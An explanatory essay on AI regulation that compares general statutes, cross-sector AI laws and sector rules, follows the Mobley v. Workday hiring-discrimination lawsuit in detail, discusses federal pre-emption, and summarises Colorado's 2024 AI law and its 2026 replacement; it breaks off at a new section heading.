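# General AI Laws: Minimal Guardrails versus Governing for Public Benefit

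## What general AI laws do and what critics say they leave out

Three layers of law apply to artificial intelligence. The oldest consists of general statutes, which ban such things as discrimination, deception and the misuse of personal data, whatever technology a company uses. Cross-sector AI laws, which lawyers often call horizontal, are newer. They regulate AI itself and apply one set of duties across many or all fields of use. Sector laws, also known as vertical laws, govern a single field such as medicine, education or road transport, usually through its own regulator, and apply to AI when it is used in that field.

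In the United States, a general statute may apply when a company advertises its chatbot as accurate and objective but adjusts the answers in ways its customers would not expect. The FTC (2026), the federal consumer protection agency, proposes a policy statement on how the long-standing ban on deceptive practices applies to companies that market AI. According to National Law Review's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Policy Statement* (2026), the possible deception is promising accuracy and then altering outputs in a way that does not match the promise. The EU AI Act, a cross-sector law, requires transparency for chatbots whether they sell train tickets or help with homework. Under sector law, a carmaker that adds automated driving support has to meet the safety and roadworthiness standards for cars.

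Cross-sector AI laws mostly work as guardrails. They forbid or limit harmful conduct and leave the choice among permitted uses to the market. Their critics want governments to also steer which kinds of AI companies build and people use, through taxes, grants, purchasing, approval standards or public provision. The aim of steering is public benefit, which means gains to people other than the buyer and seller, or gains to users that the price does not reflect.

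### The argument in four steps

1. General statutes, more than laws about AI, govern AI today.
2. A law for every sector can impose only duties that make sense in every sector.
3. Duties of that kind block some harms, but they do not choose among the uses that remain lawful.
4. So a government that wants public benefit from AI needs other tools too.

The first three steps are factual claims. The fourth adds a value judgement that a government should care which lawful products people end up with, and a prediction that the other tools will work. A reader can accept the factual claims and still reject the conclusion, because they think the choice belongs to buyers and sellers or that officials will choose badly.

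Practitioners mostly agree with the critics about the reach of general statutes. Clearwater, in *No new acronyms required*, an opinion piece for privacy professionals, argues that the laws with real force in 2026 are the privacy, civil rights, consumer protection and cybersecurity laws that companies already deal with every day. He sees no need for a comprehensive AI statute. He also expects accountability to fall on the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system on or for other people, because risk becomes concrete when the system is used.

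*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines rules outside the United States and China for general-purpose AI, meaning models usable for many tasks. Only 22 percent of the provisions it found are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI, and four in five of the governing bodies have mandates older than the technology. These figures show that even rules aimed at AI rely largely on older institutions. They do not directly measure how much general statutes contribute to governing AI, because the count excludes ordinary statutes that do not mention an AI-specific harm.

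Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that American state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the number of the year before, and enacted almost 150. Many state AI laws don't fit neatly into any of the three layers, because they are about AI but each deals with only one harm. For example, over half the states restrict deceptive AI-generated campaign media or require disclaimers on it, and nearly all ban deepfake intimate images.

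How far older general statutes cover AI is also disputed, and depends on how far agencies are willing to apply them and whether courts agree. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the FTC pursues false claims about AI products but avoids enforcement theories that might impede innovation. The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy came almost four months late. According to Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, some observers had assumed by then that the Commission had dropped the idea, partly because it was legally dubious.

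The second step of the argument is about drafting duties that make sense everywhere. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, compared European and Chinese rules while the EU was still negotiating its Act. It concluded that a purely horizontal law, one that covers all AI, cannot set meaningfully specific requirements for every application. China instead regulated types of algorithm one at a time. Providers of recommendation algorithms there must avoid setting overly demanding workloads for delivery drivers, and providers of deepfake tools must obtain consent from the people whose faces or voices they manipulate. Neither duty could apply to all AI, because each concerns something only some systems do.

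Engineers and lawyers give different reasons for supplementing general AI rules with rules for specific fields. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) argues that tolerance for error varies by field, so general standards can provide a framework, but a tool for clinical decisions or automated driving also needs its own metrics and thresholds. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) argues that the reasons behind the rules also vary by field. A false positive is serious in criminal law, which presumes innocence, but in a film recommender it only means that someone watches a film they don't enjoy.

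But the same general duty can require different things in different settings. Reasonable care means one thing in a clinic and another in a warehouse, and courts, standards bodies and regulators work out the difference. Carnegie expected the EU's law to work this way. It also saw advantages in horizontal law, which gives businesses a predictable set of tools and covers gaps where an overtaxed sector regulator lacks the capacity to consider AI. It thought a patchwork of sector-specific rules would probably make compliance messy. So the argument holds for the text of a law, but less firmly for what officials build around it.

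It is unclear whether anyone fills in what general AI laws leave out. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) found that most federal AI documents give at most a few sentences to how AI is governed in the sectors they mention. Existing safety standards may already cover some uses of AI in those sectors, as the paper notes, so a short passage does not prove a gap in governance.

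### Three products and one firm

Invented numbers can illustrate the third and fourth steps. In this example, a firm can build one of three products and cares only about profit. The last column, profit plus public benefit minus harm, is a rough measure of what society gains.

| Product | Profit | Public benefit | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 1 | 13 |
| C | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 |

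With no law, the firm builds C, the worst of the three for everyone else. A guardrail that limits harm to 3 rules out C. The firm then builds A, because it earns 10 from A and only 6 from B, and the total rises from 3 to 9. B would bring the total to 13, but the harm limit doesn't change the fact that the firm earns 4 less from it. A subsidy of 5 for B raises the firm's earnings from B to 11, so the firm switches. The subsidy moves money from taxpayers to the firm, so the total stays at 13, minus the cost of raising the tax.

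The guardrail does more good here than the subsidy, 6 points compared with 4. It also lowers the subsidy needed to get B built. Without the guardrail, a subsidy of 5 would fail because the firm would still earn more from C (12) than from B (11). If the firm instead had to pay for all the harm it causes, it would still build A, which would earn 8, compared with 5 for B and 3 for C. The firm doesn't build B because nobody pays it for most of the good B would do.

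All this assumes that the state knows B is better than A. For that, it only needs to know that B's benefit is above 4, not the exact figure. If the benefit is actually 3, the subsidy leaves society worse off than the harm limit alone would.

The table also depends on judgements it does not show. Someone has to decide what counts as public benefit before anyone can score it 8. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance*, finds broad agreement that AI should contribute to the common good but no clarity about what that means. Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, argues that injuries to dignity, autonomy and equality do not fit well into a framework that manages risk. This is also a problem for the table's harm column, since trading a 2 against a 10 is a way of managing risk.

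The firm in the example always builds something. Kaminski argues that choosing risk regulation already means choosing to develop and use AI, on the presumption that the technology needs only minor adjustments. Hartzog, in *We Need Stronger Safeguards from Artificial Intelligence*, complains that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether particular systems should exist at all. He wants outright bans on practices such as emotion recognition and social scoring. These are also criticisms of guardrails, but they call for more prohibition, and a subsidy for B would not address them.

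The economists Mazzucato and Gernone (2024) argue in *Governments Must Shape AI Future* that regulation is necessary but insufficient, and that governments should shape markets for the common good. One of their examples is GPS, which the US Department of Defense designed for military use. The government deliberately degraded the public signal, but under President Clinton it made the system more responsive to civil and commercial users. By their account, a wave of innovation in navigation, logistics and location services followed. The example is encouraging, but it was an easy case because the government already owned the satellites. It only had to change its own product and did not have to persuade a private firm not to build something.

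Curl and Rozenshtein are less enthusiastic about regulation in general. They argue that government purchasing, technical standards, antitrust enforcement and investment in defensive technology may each work better, depending on the harm, and that market pressure will sometimes be enough. They add that an unenforceable measure may be worse than none because it creates an illusion of oversight.

### The law of the horse

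Doubts about special laws for new technology are older than the AI boom. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, Easterbrook (1996), a federal appeals judge, told a Chicago conference on internet law that its subject made about as much sense as a law of the horse. Many cases concern horse sales, racing, veterinary care or kicks, but a student who read every kicking case would still not understand torts, the law of civil wrongs. Easterbrook wanted lawyers to get the general rules right and then apply them to computers.

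His second argument was that lawyers' beliefs about computers were probably false and their predictions worthless. The law, he said, had not yet caught up with the photocopier. He therefore advised, "If you don't know what is best, let people make their own arrangements." He still thought the state could make rules clearer, create property rights where none existed and help set up institutions for bargaining. Because legislators make mistakes, including under pressure from interest groups, he preferred initial assignments of rights that people could easily reverse.

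This objection is stronger against steering than against guardrails, because subsidizing B requires exactly the knowledge that Easterbrook thought officials lacked. But his own remedy, bargaining, would bring about B only if the people who gain from it could find the firm and pay it, which they seldom can when thousands of strangers each gain a little.

Lessig (1999) replied in *The Law of the Horse* that people could learn something general about regulation from cyberspace. He argued that four things constrain behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the built or natural features of the world. Online, the architecture is code. A shopkeeper can see that a customer is a child, so a ban on selling pornography to children works in a shop, but website operators at the time could not. A shopper notices a guard who follows her around and writes down what she looks at, and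 can go elsewhere, whereas a web store can track her in the same way without her knowing. Both differences come from how people wrote the code, not from the nature of the internet. People could write it differently, and governments could push them to do so.

Lessig's reply supports the critics of general AI law on one point, because if design constrains people as law does, then letting the market choose among lawful designs is itself a decision with consequences. But Lessig wanted to show that governments can change code. He was not arguing for any particular regulation, and his four constraints do not show whether officials know enough to choose well.

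The disagreement has softened in discussions of AI. Clearwater draws on both men's views and expects mature legal concepts to handle most AI issues, with carefully limited additions where the gaps are undeniable. Ng, writing as a law student in Singapore, points out that company law also grew out of contract, tort and criminal law, yet is accepted as a field of its own.

### Too heavy and too weak

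People who call a law thin may mean that it puts little burden on companies, with few duties, small penalties and lax enforcement. Or they may mean that it contains almost nothing about what AI should achieve in a given field. A law can be thin in one sense but not the other. A company can spend heavily on risk files for a hospital scheduling tool without having to show that the hospital runs any better. A city can also pursue a clear purpose without burdening anyone, for example by offering a contract for whichever software most reduces waiting at bus stops.

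Confusion between the two explains why the same law so often draws opposite complaints. Carnegie noted that business groups expected the EU's broad approach to stifle innovation. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Harvard's Ash Center, calls the Act's list of covered uses impressive but finds the framework insufficient. It argues that the framework often misses harms from making AI, such as bad labour conditions and climate damage, fails to ban some dangerous uses, and has no strategy for tracking new harms as systems grow more powerful. Both complaints can be right, because one is about the law's effect on innovation and the other is about its coverage and aims. The case for steering depends only on the complaint about purpose, which heavier duties would not resolve.

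### More than reactive and punitive

Allen and colleagues take that complaint furthest. They argue that AI governance should start by asking whether the technology advances human flourishing, a question they think product teams rarely ask, rather than be a "reactive, punitive, status-quo-defending enterprise". In their view, flourishing requires autonomy, which includes both negative liberties that protect a person's body, property, conscience and speech from interference and positive liberties that give people a share in governing their communities. They say existing AI frameworks concentrate on negative liberties, and so protect individuals without a view of where society should go. Their alternative, power-sharing liberalism, adds democratic participation and economic empowerment to the goals of AI policy.

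They turn this into six tasks for government:

- block and mitigate harm from making and using AI;
- detect new capabilities and keep them under human control;
- block bad actors;
- steer toward public goods, including through research funding;
- build up public-sector expertise;
- strengthen the democratic institutions that do the steering.

The first three are mostly guardrail work, and on these Allen and colleagues concede a good deal to the defenders of general law. They accept that existing agencies, with more technical staff, can deal with many near-term harms under existing rules on rights and discrimination, and they do not want the public sector to take over markets. But they think governance should go further. They write that most policy frameworks are "overweighted in their focus on risks", and that some useful things will need public investment because commercial sale is not the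 best way to develop them. The opportunities they list include personalised learning, drug development and better access to expert advice.

The steering task is also where the paper offers the least. It recommends that policy attend to opportunities as much as to harms and look for opportunities in health, democracy and the economy, and it says that pursuing them will take public research money. It gives no method for ranking one opportunity above another. Of the three products, the paper would have governments look for B, but it provides no test for recognising it, and Allen and colleagues admit that work remains to identify the opportunities.

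Allen and colleagues instead address who should decide. Coeckelbergh sees a democratic deficit in AI governance, which tends to treat political questions as technical ones, and the sixth task responds to the same worry. Allen and colleagues recommend ranked-choice or approval voting, non-partisan primaries and new digital tools for public participation. These may be good reforms, but they are slow, and they make sound AI policy depend on fixing much else. Easterbrook's warning about interest groups also still applies, since the maker of A can lobby for the subsidy too.

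## Mobley v. Workday: employment law applied to an AI hiring tool

Mobley v. Workday is the best-known American test of whether general statutes can govern AI. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. The main statutes he relies on date from 1964, 1967 and 1990, long before anyone sold such software.

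Almost four years later, no court has decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. The rulings so far cover whom the applicants may sue, under which laws, with what evidence, and how large their group can be.

### One hundred rejections

The US District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) summarised Mobley's account in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening tools, and they rejected him every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard whose requirements matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. His résumé shows a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so software could infer his race and rough age. Many employers also made him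 take personality tests, on which he says people with depression tend to do worse.

Workday denies the allegations and told HR Dive (2026) that it does not train its recruiting tools to use or even identify race, age or disability. That is a good answer to a charge of deliberate bias but a weaker one to Mobley's theory, because a tool can mark people down for their college or graduation year without identifying anyone's race or age.

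Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications through Workday and more than 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. Mobley's 100 straight rejections are therefore unusual enough to justify asking questions. But if a million people each applied 100 times, nearly 400 of them would have the same record by chance, and real odds vary widely between jobs and applicants.

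### A software vendor as an agent

Federal employment discrimination law covers employers, and Workday said it was only a vendor. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not allege enough facts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* She let him file a second complaint, and in July 2024 she allowed the core of it to proceed.

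The judge relied on the statutes' definition of "employer", which includes "any agent" of an employer. She held that if an employer hands a traditional function, such as rejecting applicants, to an outside company, that company can itself be liable. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had handed such a function to Workday.

Lin also explained which vendors would not count as an employer's agents. If an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be its agent, because the program plays no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider would not become an agent by delivering rejections, either. Mobley alleges that Workday's tools, by contrast, recommend some applicants and reject others.

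Lin considered what would happen without agency liability. She imagined a vendor knowingly selling a tool that rejects every graduate of a historically Black college, without telling the employers who buy it. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination, so it seemed to Lin that nobody would be liable. Workday argued that legislators should fill any such gap. Lin replied that Congress had already done so by including "agent" in the definition of "employer", and she found nothing in the statutes or case law that treats a task differently because software performs it.

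Mobley lost on two other points. Lin ruled that Workday is not an employment agency, because it does not find candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing about a tool's unequal effects is not the same as intending them. The remaining claims alleged disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling established only that these claims could proceed.

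### From one applicant to more than 15,000

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) applies a test "loosely akin to a plausibility standard", and its only direct effect was that applicants would be notified of the lawsuit. Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that the alleged discrimination being widespread was no reason to withhold notice. She reasoned that whether the system disadvantages older applicants has the same answer for all of them, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its output. Workday could still ask her to break up the group after both sides had gathered evidence.

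Three rulings in 2026 settled, for now, which laws apply. In March, Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. HR Dive notes that the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits had held the opposite. Their decisions do not bind a court in California, but they show that this part of the case is vulnerable on appeal. In July, according to the docket summary in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the question immediately to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above hers. If that court eventually sides with the other two, the age group's claims will fail whatever the software did.

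In between, in June, Lin rejected Workday's argument that California's civil rights statute could not cover applicants who live elsewhere. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain the reasoning in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, an analysis from the law firm Duane Morris. The statute reaches conduct inside California even when the applicant lives outside it, and the plaintiffs say that Workday designs, maintains and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Lin also held that Workday's liability would rest on its own conduct, so the plaintiffs do not have to prove that a customer broke the law. If Lin's reading of the statute's reach stands, one state's general statute could govern hiring software across the country.

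In September the plaintiffs asked to bring class claims of race, sex, age and disability discrimination. A class normally includes everyone who fits its definition, while people have to opt in to a collective like the one for age. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed the classes on November 10, saying they would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. Workday also asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It argues that for the overwhelming majority of them, there is no evidence that its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

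### How disparate impact works

Suppose a screening tool passes 500 of 1,000 applicants under 40 and 350 of 1,000 applicants aged 40 or over.

1. Work out each group's pass rate. Here they are 50 percent and 35 percent.
2. Divide the lower rate by the higher one: 35 / 50 = 0.70.
3. Compare the result with 0.80. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The older group would have needed 400 passes to reach it.
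4. Check that the gap is not a fluke. With 1,000 people in each group, chance would almost never produce a gap this wide. With 20 in each group, 10 passes against 7 gives the same ratio and could easily be luck.

Dividing one group's selection rate by another's, as the four-fifths rule does, is a natural first step in an age case. The rule itself is neither a legal limit nor a safe harbour, and the guidelines that contain it do not cover age. After showing a significant disparity, the plaintiff must still identify the specific practice at issue and show that it caused the disparity.

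Pooling results across employers can mislead. In another invented example, the tool passes older and younger applicants at the same rate at each employer, but a larger share of the older applicants apply to the employer that is harder to get into, so their pooled pass rate is lower.

| Employer | Under 40: passed / applied | 40 and over: passed / applied | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 480 / 800 (60%) | 120 / 200 (60%) | 1.00 |
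| Y | 40 / 200 (20%) | 160 / 800 (20%) | 1.00 |
| Both | 520 / 1,000 (52%) | 280 / 1,000 (28%) | 0.54 |

The combined ratio looks terrible even though the tool treats both groups alike at each employer. Pooling can also hide real bias. So Workday has a point that differences between customers matter, but they are a reason to collect detailed data and compare similar jobs, not proof that no common question exists.

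If the plaintiff proves a disparity in a race or sex case, the employer can still defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative, identified by the plaintiff, that has less discriminatory effect. Age claims are easier to defend against because the employer only has to show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and it need not have chosen the least harmful method. Suppose a tool marks down programmers who have not used a certain language in the past five years, and this excludes older applicants at a higher rate. An employer could defend that as reasonable even if a short skills test would have excluded fewer of them.

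The order of these steps is relevant to the critics' complaint that general law barely addresses what AI should achieve. A tool that rejected 60 percent of every group at random would have a ratio of 1.00. It would be useless to employers and unfair to good applicants, but it would not violate disparate-impact law, because whether a tool identifies good workers matters only as a defence, after someone has proved a disparity. These statutes also do not reward a vendor whose tool finds capable people whom recruiters overlook.

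### Injury and evidence

Even as a guardrail, a general statute works only if someone notices an injury. Mobley noticed because some rejections came implausibly fast. Most applicants get a form email or silence, from software and human recruiters alike. In its November filings, which Bot Mutiny summarises, Workday uses this against the plaintiffs, who report the same outcomes from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The similarity also means that applicants cannot tell from their own experience whether an AI tool scored them, which makes it hard for anyone to know that they have a claim.

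The plaintiffs also need evidence, which they have struggled to provide. The division above requires only the number of applicants and the number who passed in each of the two groups. Workday says the data from discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other, contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age. It says the expert also declined to give an opinion on causation.

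The data are missing partly because Workday's customers own them. Workday's standard contract says that each customer owns its own content, so in May 2026 the court held that Workday did not control the applicant data and could not be forced to produce them (CDF Labor Law, 2026). Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some customers subpoenaed by the plaintiffs told them to get the data from Workday. The magistrate judge encouraged everyone involved to resolve the dispute by agreement.

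The same ruling also denied the plaintiffs the data from Workday's own bias tests, holding that it was protected by attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice confidential. Workday had said that its lawyers selected the data, that the purpose was legal advice and that it had not given the data to a regulator. In an earlier dispute in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted Workday's statement that no data existed on the group membership of the people in its bias evaluations. The plaintiffs did win one request, and Workday has to hand over the workforce demographics reports it prepared for the government because it uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

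Maatman and colleagues advise companies to run bias tests under the direction of lawyers so that the results stay privileged. This is sensible advice for a client, but it leaves the public with less information. A law requiring companies to file their test results with a regulator would probably weaken the privilege claim, since one of the facts in Workday's favour was that it had filed nothing. A law about AI could have this advantage over a general statute even if it imposed no new standard of fairness.

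### A willing enforcer

A government agency can, if it chooses to, demand evidence that private plaintiffs struggle to get. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, supported Mobley at first. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that the EEOC later deleted the guidance on AI hiring tools it had cited, and that President Trump then signed an executive order on April 23, 2025, directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement.

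The order did not repeal any statute. Lin certified the age collective about three weeks later, and the case continued with private lawyers. According to HR Dive, she relied in March 2026 on the EEOC's longstanding view that the age statute covers applicants, which she found persuasive. But the law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, treats disparate impact as a theory under political pressure, and a president can withdraw the government's support for it without a vote in Congress.

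Private enforcement has its own weaknesses. It depends on people who can spend years on a case they may lose, and on lawyers who can manage an enormous amount of technical evidence. Law360 reports that in January 2026 Lin said the evidence indicated that the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

While Mobley relies on employment law, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating AI companies under its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, without a new AI law. In October 2026, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC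 is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026).

The FTC could use a subpoena to demand internal documents without first persuading a judge it had a plausible case, while Mobley spent 17 months getting past motions to dismiss. A subpoena is not a finding that anyone broke the law, but Anthropic said the probe could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

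### The case that existing law is enough

Lin's agency ruling is one of the better examples supporting the view that existing law is enough, and Mobley's troubles with evidence do not refute that view. Lin applied a broad definition that Congress wrote in the 1960s to a new technology, without waiting for a new statute.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that general laws adapt well because they target a harm without specifying the technology. A law against fraud needs no amendment when fraudsters change tools, and it does not favour one technology over another. Cato points to the securities industry's self-regulator, FINRA, which reminded its members that existing rules cover their use of AI, without creating new obligations. Courts have likewise used ordinary rules of professional conduct to sanction lawyers who filed briefs with citations invented by AI.

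Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and argues that new technology laws tend to do damage. In his history, people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate, as they did with the printing press, comic books and video games. He gives three reasons to expect poor results:

- Organised industries shape the rules, which then protect the largest companies. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify ages, the small platform Bluesky stopped operating there.
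- Legislators lack the scattered, fast-changing knowledge they would need to write good detailed rules.
- Procedure makes rules slow to revise, so they outlive the technology they describe.

Dickinson shares Easterbrook's doubts about officials' foresight and adds that general rules treat politically favoured and unfavoured people alike. He accepts that law must sometimes change but wants changes to be "rare, modest, and general".

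State officials also take the view that they can apply existing laws to AI. Buchalter's *States Do Not Need an AI Law to Enforce AI* (2026) summarises a memorandum of February 25, 2026, in which Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, explains how the state's civil rights, privacy, consumer protection and antitrust statutes apply to AI. A biased credit model would lead to a discrimination case, and pricing software that helps competitors coordinate would lead to an antitrust case. Texas had already used its deceptive practices statute in 2024 to reach a settlement over claims about the accuracy of a healthcare AI product.

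These arguments make a strong case that the law reaches AI, but a weaker one that anyone can prove a violation. Dickinson's preferred tools include tort and contract, but Mobley depends on the ban on discrimination in hiring, which legislators passed because they thought the older common law was not enough. The ban is general in that it covers every technology, but it was also a deliberate political intervention.

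Connecticut went further than the memorandum. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a state law in force since October 1 bars employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims. This is close to the modest change Dickinson allows, since it clarifies an existing duty without adding a separate standard for software.

Cato also concedes that general law can fit AI badly, and that overzealous agencies can apply it so broadly that it blocks useful products. Cato suggests regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators temporarily suspend some rules, often with substitute requirements, to learn whether the suspended rules still serve a purpose.

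### Fifty regulatory gaps

In Brookings' *Can existing laws cope with the AI revolution?*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez makes a rare attempt to count the gaps in existing law. He sampled academic literature on AI from the hard and social sciences and found fifty existing or expected gaps in American regulation. He sorted them into four categories adapted from a framework by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses.

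| Category | Share | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty: new behaviour needs a tailored response | 12% | 6 | Approving medical software that keeps learning |
| Obsolescence: a rule becomes irrelevant or unenforceable | 20% | 10 | Safe-driver discounts for people whose cars drive themselves |
| Targeting: a rule covers too much or too little | 26% | 13 | Drunk-driving law applied to a passenger in a fully autonomous car |
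| Uncertainty: nobody is sure how to classify the technology | 42% | 21 | What counts as an autonomous weapon |

Gutierrez concludes that governments can deal with most of AI's challenges by adapting existing rules, and that even the novel gaps rarely call for a complete overhaul. This supports Cato and Dickinson against anyone who wants to start from scratch, but it doesn't support leaving the law alone, because somebody still has to address the 88 percent of gaps that are not novel by updating obsolete rules, retargeting badly aimed ones and clarifying uncertain ones.

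The count gives each gap equal weight, so a car insurance discount counts as much as a weapons system. It also depends on which problems academics chose to write about. The examples are cars, weapons and medical imaging rather than general-purpose chatbots.

Mobley fits the largest of the four categories because it was uncertain whether a screening vendor is an "agent." A judge resolved that question, at least for her own court. But the dispute over whether the age statute protects applicants is older than the case and has nothing to do with AI. The plaintiffs' biggest practical problem also wouldn't fit easily into the four categories, because the rule is clear enough but the data are missing.

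### Pre-emption and "generally applicable" law

What general statutes can do matters more if Congress stops states from passing their own AI laws through federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress considered and rejected a moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025, and Senator Ted Cruz introduced another that September. Supporters say states would keep their power over fraud, discrimination and privacy because such proposals usually spare "generally applicable" laws. Cato describes a test based on whether a law's primary purpose is to regulate AI.

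Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, finds little agreement about what “generally applicable” means. At a minimum, a generally applicable law does not single out AI, so California's law on transparency for frontier AI developers would probably not be protected from preemption. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify because it bans unauthorised copying of an artist's voice by any technology, but legislators plainly passed it because of AI. Bullock also asks whether older laws qualify if they happen to burden AI more than other technologies. He found no case law that settles these questions and expects courts to disagree.

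The distinction is easy to apply to some hiring laws. California's civil rights statute, which the Workday plaintiffs rely on, covers discrimination by any means and would almost certainly survive. Colorado's statutes on automated decisions are about the technology and would be an obvious target. Connecticut's ban on the AI defence is harder to classify because it mentions AI, but only to confirm that an existing duty applies. Cato wants Congress to clarify that a state does not lose protection merely by updating a general law in this way.

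An exception for general law would preserve the statutes but not provide the evidence or enforcers they need. For example, states that could no longer require companies to disclose bias tests for AI would have to rely more on lawsuits like Mobley's, while federal agencies are under orders to abandon the legal theory behind his case.

The proposals had not settled the issue nationally by autumn 2026. On October 9, Londono (2026) was still urging Congress in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* to make any federal framework a single pre-emptive statute, this time in response to a plan from Senator Maria Cantwell. Until Congress enacts such a statute, states can keep writing AI laws and enforcing their older laws.

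## Colorado's AI law and its 2026 replacement

Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, homes and other important matters. The General Assembly's replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops that duty. It gives people notice that software is involved, an explanation if the decision goes against them, and a chance to correct their data and ask for human review. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Statement of Basis, Specific Statutory Authority, and Purpose* (2026), and it applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027.

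### Duty by duty

Both AI laws apply across sectors and cover "consequential decisions", which affect whether, or on what terms, someone gets a job, a school place, a home, a loan, insurance, health care or a public benefit. The 2024 law also covered legal services.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in one | Technology whose output "materially influences" one |
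| Preventing discrimination | Developers and deployers must use reasonable care | No new duty; existing discrimination law applies |
| Risk management programme | Required of deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | Yearly, and after major changes | None |
| Discovered discrimination | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No report |
| Developer's documents | Uses, training data, limits, tests for bias | Uses, training data, limits, instructions |
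| Notice before the decision | The system's purpose and the kind of decision | That the technology is in use; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after a refusal | Main reasons, the system's role, data and sources | The decision and the system's role within 30 days; more on request |
| Correcting personal data | Yes | Yes, but not scores, predictions or opinions |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
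| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The new law keeps most of the rights of people who are refused, but drops the work that the 2024 law would have required companies to do before refusing anyone. The law firm Davis Polk counts the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care among the most controversial parts of the 2024 law.

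Much of the duty of reasonable care in Colorado's 2024 law would have consisted of paperwork. A developer that complied with specified provisions, such as giving deployers a statement about the system, would have been presumed to have used reasonable care, according to Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The attorney general could have rebutted the presumption, but would have needed evidence that the developer had been careless despite completing the paperwork.

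SB 26-189 relies heavily on sector law. Insurers subject to Colorado's existing statute on insurance algorithms count as complying in their insurance business. Most of the new duties do not apply to medical devices that the federal Food and Drug Administration oversees, or to hospitals and other organisations under federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. Schools can use their existing procedures for student records. The legislature also wrote that explanations may need different content in different fields, and told the attorney general to write rules that account for sector practices. It seems to have shared the critics' doubt that one set of duties can suit every field.

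### A refused car loan

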